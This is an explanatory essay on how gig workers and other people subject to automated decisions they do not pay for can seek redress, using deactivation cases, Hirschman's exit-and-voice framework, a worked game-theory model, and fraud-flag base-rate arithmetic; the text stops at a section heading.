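# How people subject to AI decisions can push back when they are not the customer

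## People who are subject to AI decisions but do not pay for them

Organisations use artificial intelligence and simpler software to decide things such as which courier gets an order, whether a driver's account stays open, and who passes the identity check for unemployment benefit. The people affected often did not choose the system and do not pay for it. If it treats them badly, they can appeal, demand their data, sue, go to a regulator or organise with others. Each of these is a recourse channel, a way to get a decision or the system behind it changed. Much of the evidence on how well these channels work comes from platform work, where an app assigns rides, deliveries and other jobs to workers. The software may also price, monitor, rate and end a person's work, which is called algorithmic management.

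In November 2023 Uber emailed Steve McDougall, who delivered food by e-bike in Gloucester, Massachusetts, to say it had deactivated his account for "fraudulent activity." It gave no details. He had made 1,720 deliveries over more than three years. He appealed at once, and three months later Uber replied that a review had confirmed the fraud. His income fell from about $900 a week, earned through Uber Eats and DoorDash, to $500 in a good week.

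The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, describes a possible cause. McDougall often delivered to a woman who ordered from Dunkin' several times a day. So did Peter Calnan, a retired police officer who had received an identically worded email a few months earlier. Uber's incentive schemes reward couriers for volume, and software may have mistaken the woman's frequent orders for collusion. Uber said only that it had flagged both men after "a pattern of unusual behavior" and, on reviewing the cases again, had found them eligible to return. The woman had little to complain about, since any courier nearby could bring the coffee. For the same reason, Uber very probably lost no orders when it removed a courier who worked for it six days a week.

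### Deployers, decision subjects and customers

Uber is the deployer in this case, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape decisions about people. McDougall is a decision subject, a person those decisions are about, whether or not he pays for the system. The customer is whoever pays for the service or the system, and the seller loses revenue if they leave.

The part about departure matters because a platform can take money from several sides. Uber's *Revenue Recognition* disclosure, from its annual report for 2025, treats riders as customers in some markets. In others, drivers pay Uber a service fee for using the platform, so an accountant could reasonably call the driver a customer. But if one driver leaves and another takes the trip, Uber still collects the fee. A single driver is therefore not a customer by the test of lost revenue, unless drivers are scarce.

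Restaurants on a delivery app are both decision subjects and customers, because software can close their storefronts and they pay commission. Uber's chief executive told investors in the company's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that AI agents had cut "false-positive store closures" by more than 15%. A wrongly closed restaurant takes no orders and pays no commission, which is probably part of the reason Uber works on the problem.

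Decision subjects who are not customers fall into roughly three groups. One is workers on two-sided platforms, businesses that bring two groups together and earn from the trade between them. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* cites estimates of 43 million people in platform work in the European Union in 2025, and as many as 435 million earning income through labour platforms worldwide. These workers can leave, and many have a second app on their phone, but one departure is hard to notice at a company the size of Uber, which counted 9.7 million monthly drivers and couriers at the end of 2025, up 19% in a year.

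Other people face a system that their employer or insurer bought. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) lists faces, badge swipes, emails, keystrokes and rest times among the things employers now scan. The employer is the software firm's customer. An employee who gets a bad score has no contract with that firm, and a job applicant whom the software rejects has no contract with the firm or the employer. Patients are harder to classify because many of them pay premiums. But where an employer picks the health plan, losing that employer would matter more to the insurer than losing a single patient.

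Other people depend on a state agency and have no alternative to it. "Lucy", a 29-year-old mother of two in Houston, applied for unemployment benefits in January 2021. Texas turned her down on 9 February because she had failed an automated identity check, according to Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021). If a claimant like her gives up, the agency has one fewer payment to make. Lucy delivered groceries for a living, so she was a platform worker as well as a claimant, and she was not the customer in either role.

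### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual tools for thinking about unhappy customers come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman observed that every organisation's product or service sometimes gets worse without anyone at the top intending it. He asked what might make such an organisation recover, whereas economists mostly trusted competition to eliminate it. He found two signals that could prompt a recovery, which he called exit and voice. Exit is leaving, as when customers stop buying or members quit. Voice is any attempt to change the organisation's conduct instead of leaving, from a complaint at the counter to a lawsuit.

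When quality drops, exit alerts a firm through lost revenue: some customers leave, revenue falls, and management looks for the cause. Hirschman noticed that this requires a mix of alert customers, who leave quickly enough for management to notice a problem, and sluggish ones, who keep the firm in business by paying while it fixes the problem. Voice gives management more information, because customers who complain can name the fault. But complaining takes time and effort, and its result depends on whether anyone has a reason to listen. A believable threat to leave gives management a reason, and political scientists have since built formal models of when that threat works.

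Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is an attachment to an organisation that delays exit. A loyal member stays longer than the quality of the service would justify and spends some of that time arguing for improvement. Hirschman thought the delay valuable because easy exit can reduce voice. His example was the Nigerian railway of the 1960s, which kept running badly while trucks took its freight, even peanuts that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Competition did not force the railway to improve because it could fall back on public money, so lost revenue did it little harm. The shippers who cared most about good service, and were likely to complain, were also the first to move to trucks, which left the railway with fewer critics.

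Exit puts pressure on a firm only if the firm will miss the dissatisfied person's money. That condition fails when the person complaining is not the customer. The Nigerian railway lost revenue but could ignore the loss. A platform that loses one courier usually loses no revenue at all, so management sees nothing in the accounts to investigate. Voice is weaker too, because the threat of leaving that normally backs it carries little weight.

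Deactivation makes matters worse because the deployer removes the worker, rather than the worker choosing to leave. To management, his absence looks like evidence that the fraud filter is working.

Something similar happens on social media, where users pay nothing and advertisers pay for their attention. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, pointed out that when a user quits one community on a platform in disgust, the company may benefit because it now has a more accurate profile to sell advertising against. Couriers are only partly comparable, because a courier locked out of Uber Eats stops producing both data and deliveries for Uber. A platform without drivers has nothing to sell, and Uber's chief executive told investors that the history of ride-hailing "has always been supply-led". If thousands of drivers left together, passengers would wait longer and revenue would presumably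 fall. Hirschman's assumption therefore fails for an individual worker but may hold for workers in large numbers.

Frey and Schneider also distinguish two kinds of voice. Affective voice is an attempt to move or persuade, which the people in charge are free to ignore. Effective voice produces a binding result through a transparent process, such as a vote. A courier's comment in an appeal form is affective, however good its argument, while a tribunal claim can be effective.

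Someone like Lucy has nowhere else to go, so in Hirschman's scheme she can rely only on voice. Voice will work only if something other than lost business, such as a court order, a fine, a strike or bad publicity, can make a deployer listen.

### What makes a system misaligned

For the purposes of recourse, a system is misaligned if its decisions systematically fail the people subject to them. This may happen because the system makes errors or because it serves the deployer's target in ways that harm those people.

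Keegan Lee's case looks like plain error, because DoorDash had nothing to gain from shutting him out. Lee delivered for the company in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and lost access to his account in May 2024 after failing a face match. DoorDash occasionally asks couriers for a new photo and compares it with one on file, to stop people sharing accounts. Lee guessed that his hair and beard might have been shorter. He sent in his driver's licence and Social Security card, and after three months the company reinstated him. DoorDash told the newspaper where The Star got the story that a human agent, not an algorithm, had made the decision, and that the evidence behind it turned out to be inaccurate. Whoever made the decision, the process failed to recognise the real account holder.

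Every identity check misidentifies some people, so a single bad match does not show that a system is misaligned. Error rates would show it, but outsiders seldom have them. In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas and found 40 who had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform had later cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. That may well be right, but the sample was not random, and "nearly half" is fewer than twenty people.

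A system can also harm people while doing what its owner wants. The online magazine Bot Populi published a researcher's account of an Indian beauty platform, here called Beauticare. All the names are pseudonyms, which makes the story hard to check. A worker named Sheetal had spent 52,000 rupees on the platform's compulsory training and kit. About a year and a half later, she got a warning in her app that her average customer rating of 4.6 out of 5 was below the minimum, which had gone up from 4.5 to 4.75. The platform blocked her two weeks later.

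Sheetal had little chance of raising her rating from 4.6 to 4.75. The platform averaged a worker's last 100 ratings, so she needed 15 more stars in total across those 100. Each new rating replaced an old one, and if the old ones averaged 4.6, a perfect five added only 0.4 of a star to the total. She therefore needed about 38 perfect ratings in a row, or nearly three a day for two weeks, and she had to finish the housework by noon before she could start work. The old procedure had given workers three chances to retrain and 20 jobs in which to recover, though even 20 perfect ratings would have raised her average only to 4.68.

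Managers told the workers who crowded into the platform's offices that the matter was out of their hands, but the researcher traced the new cut-off to a business decision, not a malfunction. The company had found that workers' average ratings tracked its Net Promoter Score, a survey measure it used to predict whether customers would stay. It was moving to a faster growth plan, so it raised the cut-off. In Hirschman's terms, the platform was paying close attention to exit by its customers, and Sheetal lost her work because it feared they would leave.

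Both kinds of failure can occur in one product. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in 2026 over automated decisions about drivers in Europe. The authority concluded that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software could flag drivers for fraud if it decided that they had taken a needless detour or accepted a trip without meaning to finish it, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. Software can be wrong about a detour, but even an accurate rating threshold can put people out of work for the sake of customer retention. Uber has appealed, and says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent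 deactivation.

The difference affects what a complaint can achieve. An appeal with new facts may undo an error. Sheetal's rating really was 4.6, so she had no new facts to offer, and only a different rule would have helped her.

### One decision or the whole system

A recourse channel that works can produce two kinds of correction. In a case correction, the deployer reverses its decision about one person or compensates that person. In a system correction, the deployer changes the rule, threshold, model or procedure so that later decisions about other people change.

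Like McDougall and Calnan, Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats courier in Canberra, got a case correction, but he had to go to a tribunal for it. The software removed him even though he had cleared the company's 85 per cent performance target after a final warning. In April 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission ruled the deactivation unfair, ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him and found that he should receive the pay he had lost, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair*. The ruling was binding and reached in public, so it was effective voice by Frey and Schneider's definition. But the order applied only to Ayyub's own account and wages.

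Beauticare made a small correction to its rating system. It used to average every rating a worker had ever received, then switched to the last 100 to make the system fairer. Veteran workers no longer had a bad first month counted against them, and they didn't have to file anything. But the company also raised the cut-off to 4.75. A deployer may change its system for the worse, so people need to check whether a change is an improvement as well as whether it happened.

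Correcting individual cases might lead the deployer to correct the system, if reversals become expensive enough or reveal a pattern it cannot ignore. It might also prevent this, because the people who pursue an appeal to the end are likely to be the most persistent and have the best documentation, and they have less reason to keep complaining once their accounts are restored. Reinstatement would then quiet them much as moving to trucks quieted the Nigerian shippers. Each appeal channel needs its own evidence to show which effect occurs.

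The channels can be compared by asking who can use each one, what it costs them, how long it takes, and what the deployer changed as a result. McDougall's appeal shows why all four questions are needed. Any courier with a deactivation email could have sent a short comment like his for free, but waiting cost him about $400 a week. Uber took three months to give its first answer, which was a refusal. It later reviewed the case again, and he was back delivering by the time the story ran in April 2025. As far as is known, Uber changed only the status of two accounts.

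That last question is usually the hardest to settle, because deployers rarely publish their rules and a company's announcement of reform is weak evidence by itself. Uber told the newspaper that it had hired more staff to review cases and had overhauled its deactivation process in 2022, the year before it deactivated McDougall.

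## When leaving puts pressure on a deployer

An unhappy courier's simplest option is to switch to another app. Leaving doesn't require a form or a lawyer, and a platform that lost enough couriers would have to find out why. But one person's departure puts pressure on a deployer only under fairly narrow conditions. Three political scientists worked out these conditions for citizens and governments, and much of their reasoning also applies to workers and platforms.

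### Leaving and complaining as a game

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's argument into a game between a citizen and a government. Put a worker in the citizen's place and a platform in the government's. The game starts just after the platform has taken something from the worker and kept it, for example by paying less per delivery. Call the amount b. The worker then has three options:

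- She leaves. She gets E, which is what leaving is worth to her compared with staying on the new terms. The platform keeps b.
- She stays and keeps quiet. She gets nothing. The platform has b and also L, the value to it of keeping her.
- She complains, which costs her c in time, effort or risk. The platform can give b back, which leaves it with L, or ignore her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying.

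Clark and colleagues call the second option loyalty, but the person stays because she has no better alternative, not out of the attachment that Hirschman meant by the word.

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last move. A worker whose complaint has failed leaves if E is above zero and otherwise stays. The platform knows this. If she would stay, it gets b + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets b by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is larger than b. The worker can predict the platform's response before she complains. If she expects it to ignore her, a complaint wastes c, so she either leaves at once or stays without complaining. If she expects it to give way, she complains as long as b − c is at least E.

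The platform therefore answers a worker's complaint only if she can credibly leave and it would lose more from her departure than it gained from the change. A worker with excellent alternatives gets nothing from a platform that does not need her. And if her alternatives are good enough, she leaves even when a complaint would have worked. Clark and colleagues mention wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to a private one instead.

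Hirschman thought that voice mattered most where people could not leave, but in this game voice is useless when they cannot leave. The conclusions differ because Hirschman had in mind accidental decline, which management would want to hear about, while Clark and colleagues assume that the government made things worse on purpose and gained what the citizen lost. Their assumption fits Sheetal's rating cut-off much better than Keegan Lee's failed face match. When a fault costs the platform money too, a complaint may work without a threat, because it gives the platform useful information.

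Clark and colleagues also consider a government that does not know whether a citizen can leave. It may give way even to citizens who could not leave, so they benefit from hiding how few alternatives they have. Hiding this is probably hard when a platform records when people work. Steve McDougall's six-day weeks would have given Uber a fair idea of how much he needed it.

### One driver, with numbers

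Suppose a platform lowers its pay rates, which costs a driver $1,000 a year and earns the platform the same amount. She has an account with a rival app, and switching to it would leave her $400 a year better off than staying on the new rates. A complaint would take $100 worth of her time. The platform collects $4,000 a year in fees from her trips, but other drivers would pick up 95% of those trips if she left, so keeping her is worth $200 a year to the platform.

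If the platform ignored her, it would lose $200 in fees and keep $1,000. She can see that, so she leaves without complaining, and the platform never learns why she left.

Now suppose drivers are scarce and others could pick up only 60% of her trips. Keeping her is worth $1,600 to the platform, more than it gains from the cut, so it would give way. She complains and ends up with $900 after the cost of complaining, instead of the $400 she would have had by leaving. If other drivers would take more than three-quarters of her trips, losing her would cost the platform less than it gains from the cut.

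If there is no rival app in town, she may have to take a job that leaves her $600 worse off than she would be under the new rates. The platform can then ignore her, no matter how badly it needs drivers.

| The driver | Her gain from leaving | Value of keeping her | Platform's payoff if it gives way | Platform's payoff if it ignores her | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has another app, easy to replace | $400 | $200 | $200 | $1,000 | She leaves without complaining |
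| Has another app, hard to replace | $400 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,000 | She complains and gets the $1,000 back |
| No other app, easy to replace | −$600 | $200 | $200 | $1,200 | She stays and keeps quiet |
| No other app, hard to replace | −$600 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $2,600 | She stays and keeps quiet |

A driver who wins may get only their own case corrected. Suppose the platform earns an extra $10 million a year by cutting rates for 10,000 drivers, and 100 of them are hard to replace and could switch to another app. The platform can quietly give those 100 drivers back their $1,000 a year each and still keep $9.9 million. It would restore the old rates for everyone only if it expected departures to cost it more than the full $10 million. That would take a large group acting together, and Clark and colleagues set aside how such a group forms.

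### Adding a legal penalty

Their game has no court or regulator. The following extension, which is not in their paper, adds F, the platform's expected penalty for ignoring a complaint (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size). Giving way still leaves the platform with L. Ignoring a worker who then leaves is now worth b − F, and ignoring one who stays is worth b + L − F.

The platform gives way to a worker who can leave if L + F is larger than b, where L is what it would lose if she left, F is the expected penalty, and b is what it gained. A dollar of expected penalty therefore counts as much as a dollar of loss from her leaving, so the penalty gives the platform a reason to respond even if L is zero. If she cannot leave, the platform does not risk losing L, and it gives way only if F alone is larger than b.

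In the example, the expected penalty for ignoring a complaint must exceed $800 to protect the easily replaced driver with a second app, and $1,000 to protect a driver with no alternative. If only one ignored complaint in 50 led to a penalty, the penalties would have to exceed $40,000 and $50,000 respectively. Complaining must also be worthwhile for the driver. If a claim costs her $1,500 in fees and lost work, she will not bring it to recover $1,000, even if she is certain to win.

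The platform must also be able to avoid the penalty by giving way. Clark and colleagues leave the harm that a complaint does to the government out of their basic game, because the government suffers it whether or not it gives in. Bad publicity likewise gives the platform no further reason to reinstate the driver if the story has already run and reinstating her would not soften it.

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If it expects to have to give the benefit back, it doesn't take it, and the citizen never has to complain. The same should apply to a platform that expects a large enough penalty. So a small number of complaints may mean either that the platform behaves well or that its workers know complaining is useless.

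A penalty can also leave the rule behind the complaint unchanged. If the platform is penalized only for ignoring a complaint, it can settle with the few drivers who complain and keep the rate cut. It would restore the old rates for all 10,000 drivers only if its expected loss from keeping the cut, including losses from drivers leaving, were more than $10 million.

### How much platforms depend on one worker

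Outsiders cannot easily observe how much a particular driver is worth to a platform. Economists have measured a related quantity, the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm, which is the percentage change in the work people do for the firm when it changes their pay by 1%. If the elasticity is low, the firm can offer worse terms and lose little work. Economists call this ability monopsony power.

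The lowest estimates come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses and researchers post small online tasks. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) reports elasticities of around 0.1, so someone who cut the reward for a task by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work, even though the next task is a click away. The estimates were similar in a large set of tasks scraped from the site and in five experiments that had randomised payments.

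Access to one competing app nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' work for Uber with respect to pay, according to Caldwell and Oehlsen's *Outside Options and Labor Supply*. The paper uses a natural experiment in which drivers differed in their access to that app. An earlier version, *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (2018), described experiments in which a national ride-hailing company offered randomly chosen drivers pay rises of different sizes.

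They also calculated the implied markdown, which is the gap between what a driver's work is worth to the firm and what the firm pays for it. It was 68% without the competitor and about 50% with it. Under the standard formula, markdown = 1/(1 + elasticity), these figures correspond to elasticities of a little under 0.5 and about 1. If Uber cut pay by 10%, it would therefore lose roughly 5% of the hours of drivers who lacked the other app and nearly 10% of the hours of those who had it.

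This is the best evidence that a second app gives drivers some power, but it also suggests that the power is limited, since the implied markdown with a competitor is still about half. Both markdowns are theoretical estimates of what a profit-seeking firm could impose, and Uber may not have imposed them. Caldwell and Oehlsen disclose that Caldwell worked under a data agreement with Uber and that Oehlsen used to work there, though Uber probably would not have wanted a finding that it has substantial power over drivers' pay.

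Drivers responded to the change in pay mostly by changing their hours. When pay rose by 10%, women became at most two percentage points more likely to drive in a given week and men one point, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Drivers might react more sharply to a cut, but few people seem to join or quit over a modest change in pay, and a platform seems more likely to notice a small fall in hours than a resignation.

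Turnover figures would show how easily platforms replace people who leave. Uber's published total gives only a partial idea. In 2025, Uber replaced every driver and courier who quit or lost an account and added about 1.5 million more. The total can hide a shortage in one city on a Friday night, but it does not suggest that Uber has to worry about losing any one driver.

None of these studies measured how workers respond to a bad fraud filter. Drivers can see a pay cut in their weekly earnings, but they usually cannot see a change in the threshold for suspending accounts until it affects them, when it is too late to leave in protest. The risk of losing drivers should therefore restrain a platform more on pay than on suspensions.

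### Airlines and their customers

Voice has a better chance when the person complaining is a customer. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied complaints to airlines on Twitter. They start from an informal bargain: the passenger complains instead of leaving, and the airline makes it up to her because it wants her future business. The bargain holds if

m × δ / (1 − δ(1 − s)) ≥ B ≥ C

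where m is the airline's profit on her in each period, δ is how much it values the next period relative to this one, s is the chance of a service failure, B is what it offers her and C is what complaining costs her. If m is $20, δ is 0.9 and s is 0.1, the airline can afford to offer up to about $95. If m is $1, it can afford less than $5. The same formula explains why a platform would offer little to a courier whose deliveries somebody else will make.

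An airline with many rivals makes so little on each passenger that it has no reason to keep her happy, and an airline with no rivals keeps her business however badly it treats her. Gans and colleagues therefore expected the most complaints where an airline was dominant but passengers still had some choice.

The researchers collected tweets to or about the seven largest US airlines from August 2012 to July 2014, and had about 3.9 million after cleaning the data. They identified the writer's home city for many of the tweets and compared the tweets with official records of delayed and cancelled flights. Because they compared airlines in the same city on the same day, weather that affected every airline could not explain the results.

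When an airline's delays and cancellations rose by one standard deviation, tweets about the airline rose by 0.078 of a standard deviation. The effect was small, but its pattern across cities fits the theory. The response was more than twice as strong where the airline had over half the flights as where it had under 30%. The published version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), reported the same pattern.

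Airlines publicly answered 21.4% of all tweets, and 34.7% of those that included the airline's Twitter name. They were more likely to answer people from cities where they had a large share of flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. Having more followers made no consistent difference, except that people in the top 1% got more replies. So the airlines seem to have cared more about a passenger's future fares than about how many people might see the tweet.

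But a reply may be only an apology. Gans and colleagues could not see private messages or refunds, or whether a passenger later switched airlines. Gans wrote in a blog post about *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* that they did not know whether complaining improved the airlines' performance. The study is good evidence that companies pay attention to valuable customers, but it does not show whether this attention leads them to correct their systems.

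A dominant platform might also earn more on each trip, but this gives its couriers less leverage than it gives an airline's passengers, because the airline loses their fares when they leave.

### How leaving could work better for workers

Several things can give a driver more leverage from leaving, even if she is easy to replace. The most common is working for more than one app. A driver who already has a second account can punish a platform without quitting. She can switch it off for an evening, and it immediately loses her hours. If thousands of drivers do this whenever the terms get worse, they put pressure on the platform without anyone organising a strike.

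Switching to a second app puts pressure on the first only if the second has enough orders at the same times and places, and the first cannot replace the couriers who leave. Otherwise the second app is closer to insurance against losing work on the first. McDougall's DoorDash account probably made his removal from Uber less damaging, but it gave him no leverage over Uber.

Driver shortages also help, by raising the value of keeping each driver. In the example, a shortage raised that value from $200 to $1,600, and a complaint that would have failed succeeded. But shortages are often local and brief. A platform can get through one by paying a bonus for a few weeks, which brings drivers back without changing the rule they object to.

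A new competitor can change things more permanently. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose citizens had mostly kept quiet for decades. When the border between Hungary and Austria opened in May 1989, they gained a way out and began to protest in large numbers. The government eventually opened the Berlin Wall, which showed that it had depended on its citizens all along. Similarly, a platform that ignores its drivers in a town with one app may turn out to need them once a second app arrives.

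That would improve automated decisions only if the platforms competed on how they make them. Drivers can compare what two apps pay, but not how often each one wrongly accuses people of fraud. A platform that advertised more lenient suspensions might also attract drivers its rivals had good reason to suspend, which would discourage it from trying. If competition for passengers pushes down the fee on each trip, each driver also becomes less valuable to the platform, much as passengers do in a crowded airline market.

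Portable ratings would help people who have built a good record on one app and would have to start again on another. Suppose a second app operates in a driver's town, but switching to it would leave her $600 a year worse off because new drivers get fewer offers. If she could take her rating with her, and it was worth $1,000 in her first year, she would be $400 better off leaving. Her threat to leave would become credible, but it would put pressure on the platform only if she was also hard to replace.

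The new platform would have to accept the rating and give it some weight, which is not guaranteed when apps score people differently. Portable data would also help the people most in need of recourse only if they could correct it first or leave out the disputed part. Otherwise, Sheetal would have taken her 4.6 to the next beauty platform, and a courier could take a mistaken fraud flag to the next app.

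### After a deactivation

All of these arguments apply only to workers who can still choose to stay. A driver whose account the platform has closed cannot threaten to leave, because it has already removed her. Her second app and portable rating may help her earn a living, but they no longer put pressure on the platform, whose only remaining reason to listen is that it may want her back.

Suppose that her return is worth the same $200 a year to the platform, that the platform believes 95% of the accounts it closes for fraud are fraudulent, and that a careful review would always find the truth. The platform would then see a 5% chance of recovering $200 and value the review at $10. If half the closures were mistakes, the review would actually be worth $100, but a platform that trusts its filter, and so rarely checks carefully, is unlikely to discover that the filter is wrong that often.

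Legal liability makes a review worth more to the platform. If a driver who was wrongly refused reinstatement had a one-in-ten chance of winning $5,000, each such refusal would cost the platform an expected $500 on top of the $200. The review would then be worth $35, which might pay for an hour of somebody's time.

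## Appeals decided by the platform itself

A driver who has lost her account usually has to appeal first to the platform that closed it. The platform wrote the rule, ran the software that applied it and pays the person who reads her appeal, and it may lose little if it decides wrongly. But an internal appeal is free, doesn't require a lawyer and can restore her income within days.

### From a signal to an outcome

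Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists the signals that can put a US account at risk. They include a rider's report that the driver smelled of alcohol, phone sensor data showing extreme speeding, and a selfie that doesn't match the profile photo. For couriers, they include cancelling an unusual number of orders after accepting them and often taking much longer than the GPS estimate. Uber also tracks ratings, and a US driver's rating is the average of the last 500 from riders.

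Software or a member of staff can flag a signal as a possible violation. Uber looks for fraud with "automated and manual systems", including reviews by fraud specialists, but does not explain which accounts a specialist examines before Uber closes them. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) describes a newer step for some kinds of report, in which the driver gets a message in the app with the main details and can respond before Uber decides. Uber promises this only "whenever possible", and it may remove access without warning for legal or safety reasons.

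Uber can then suspend the account temporarily, block certain kinds of work or close the account permanently. A courier with a problem over an alcohol delivery, for example, may lose alcohol orders but keep the rest. Uber uses the word "deactivation" only for permanent closure, so its claim that deactivations are rare excludes suspensions, even if a driver loses two weeks' work.

Uber notifies drivers of a deactivation in the app. The notice includes the reason, any earlier contact with Uber's support team and a button for requesting a review, and the driver can upload documents, photos or recordings. Uber promises that "a real person" evaluates every appeal. In Seattle, Uber also commits to replying to couriers within 14 days. It must either send the evidence and answer the courier's questions, give a date for reinstatement, or explain the extraordinary circumstances delaying the decision.

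On paper this is much better than the unexplained accusation of fraud that Steve McDougall got in 2023. But a platform can still give a broad category as its reason, and a courier cannot rebut an accusation of fraud unless he knows which deliveries looked fraudulent. Draft Dutch guidance on automated decisions sets a more useful standard. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it calls for explanations that let people check whether their data are accurate and challenge the decision.

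Uber's promises also depend on where the driver works. In Italy, Uber promises that there will "always be a manual human review". In Ghana, it offers one "where possible", while its general US policy is that manual reviews "will always play a role". In Colorado, Uber (2026) offers drivers a review if they lose access for more than seven days and cannot fix the problem themselves, except in the most serious cases. Failed background checks also usually fall outside the US appeal process because Uber treats them as a loss of eligibility, not a deactivation, so a driver whose check contained somebody else's conviction would usually need another way to challenge the decision.

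Amazon Flex, which pays drivers to deliver parcels in their own cars, rates each driver from "Fantastic" down to "At-Risk", and an at-risk driver may lose the account. Juan D., a Flex driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that he set off an hour late because his warehouse was behind. He worked past the end of his shift but could not reach one address. Amazon lowered his rating from "Fair" to "At-Risk", and his emails explaining what had happened made no difference. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that it never uses automated technology to terminate Flex drivers and that a human is always involved. That may be true, but a human who sees only a late delivery and a missing parcel has no reason to disagree with the software.

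### Why so many flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 100,000 workers, of whom 1% cheat. Its detector catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest workers. That means it flags 950 of the 1,000 cheats and 990 of the 99,000 honest workers. Just over half of the 1,940 people it flags have done nothing wrong, because honest workers outnumber cheats 99 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all workers who cheat. The same detector would produce these flags at three different base rates:

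| Workers who cheat | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 17% |

If a platform deters most cheats without changing its detector, a larger share of the people it accuses will be innocent.

Suppose that, at a base rate of 1%, a fifth of the wrongly flagged workers appeal and 80% of them win. That makes 198 appeals and about 158 restored accounts. The other 832 honest workers stay locked out, most of them because they never appealed. Those who didn't appeal may have found other work, missed the message, or assumed that nobody would read an appeal.

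The platform also learns little about its detector from these reversals. It has reversed 158 of 1,940 flags, or 8%, although 51% were wrong. If a fifth of the cheats appeal too and all of them lose, 158 of 388 appeals succeed, or 41%. If no cheats appeal, the success rate is 80%. The reversal rate and both success rates differ from the 51% error rate, and a manager who wanted reassurance could cite the 8%.

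Changing the detector can help far more people than appeals do. Suppose a stricter threshold for flagging people would catch 85% of the cheats and wrongly flag 0.3% of honest workers. The platform would miss another 100 cheats, but it would wrongly flag 297 people instead of 990. That spares 693 honest workers the need to appeal, more than four times as many as the appeals restored.

Someone has to tell the people who set the fraud detector's threshold what it mistook for fraud. If the appeals team records only "account restored", they can't use the appeal to correct the detector. The courier goes back to work under the same detector, and if he still delivers to a woman who orders coffee several times a day, it may flag him again.

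The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends several ways to make this connection in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). They include analyzing the underlying cause of each failure, recording every decision that staff override, and using feedback from affected people when the system changes. The EDPS also suggests auditing a sample of all decisions, perhaps 10%. In the example, a sample of 194 flags would contain about 99 wrong ones, so careful auditors would find that about half the flags were wrong. At an hour per flag, the audit would take 194 hours, and its result would not depend on who had appealed.

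The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be in use until its owner has fixed it. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind a delivery company.

Even good records of appeals would miss some mistakes. In November 2020 Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told Sandra C. in Austin that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots that Human Rights Watch reviewed showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She thought the course would be easier than an appeal, so she took it. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before the company restored her account. She lost hundreds of dollars. She never contested the original accusation, so a count of successful appeals would not include it as an error.

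### What workers report about appeals

Of the 40 deactivated workers in the Texas survey by Human Rights Watch, a third got no explanation, and most said the explanation was unclear or not very clear. Over a third could not work out how to appeal. If that is at all typical, a fifth may be a reasonable guess for the share of wrongly flagged workers who appeal.

The survey ran from December 2022 to March 2023. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, hired a platform worker in each of three Texas cities to recruit others online and in person, with flyers in places such as restaurants and airports. Of the 1,028 people who opened the questionnaire, 476 answered at least one question. Human Rights Watch then removed ineligible, unreliable and outlying responses, which left 127. Respondents received a $15 gift card.

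Nearly half of the 40 said that the platform had later cleared them, compared with 8% of flagged workers in the example. Part of the gap probably arises because Human Rights Watch counts temporary suspensions, which platforms may lift quickly, as deactivations. The recruiting method may also have raised the figure, because workers who never got their accounts back may have left platform work and would not have been at a restaurant to see the flyer. A clearance shows only that the platform changed its mind, and some of the workers it never cleared may have been innocent too.

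Workers can lose money even when a platform reverses its decision quickly. Favor, a Texas delivery company, accused one courier of failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had completed it, and Favor restored her account after a week. The job was her only source of income, and she fell behind on her rent.

*Algorithms of Exploitation*, which Human Rights Watch published in May 2026, extends the evidence to Lebanon, Kenya, India, Mexico and other countries through interviews with dozens of workers. It gives no new figures for how often workers are deactivated or reinstated. Susan, a driver in Nairobi, described suspensions that grew longer each time: "It starts with 24 hours, then three days, then longer." The 24-hour and three-day suspensions would not qualify for a review under Uber's seven-day rule in Colorado, even though losing a day's work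 is serious for a driver who lives on daily earnings.

Company figures would settle much of this, but neither Uber's US policy nor its April 2026 account of the process gives the number of deactivations, appeals or reinstatements. The most useful figure would be the error rate in a random audit of all flags, followed by the number of appeals, their outcomes and how long they took.

### What a human reviewer needs

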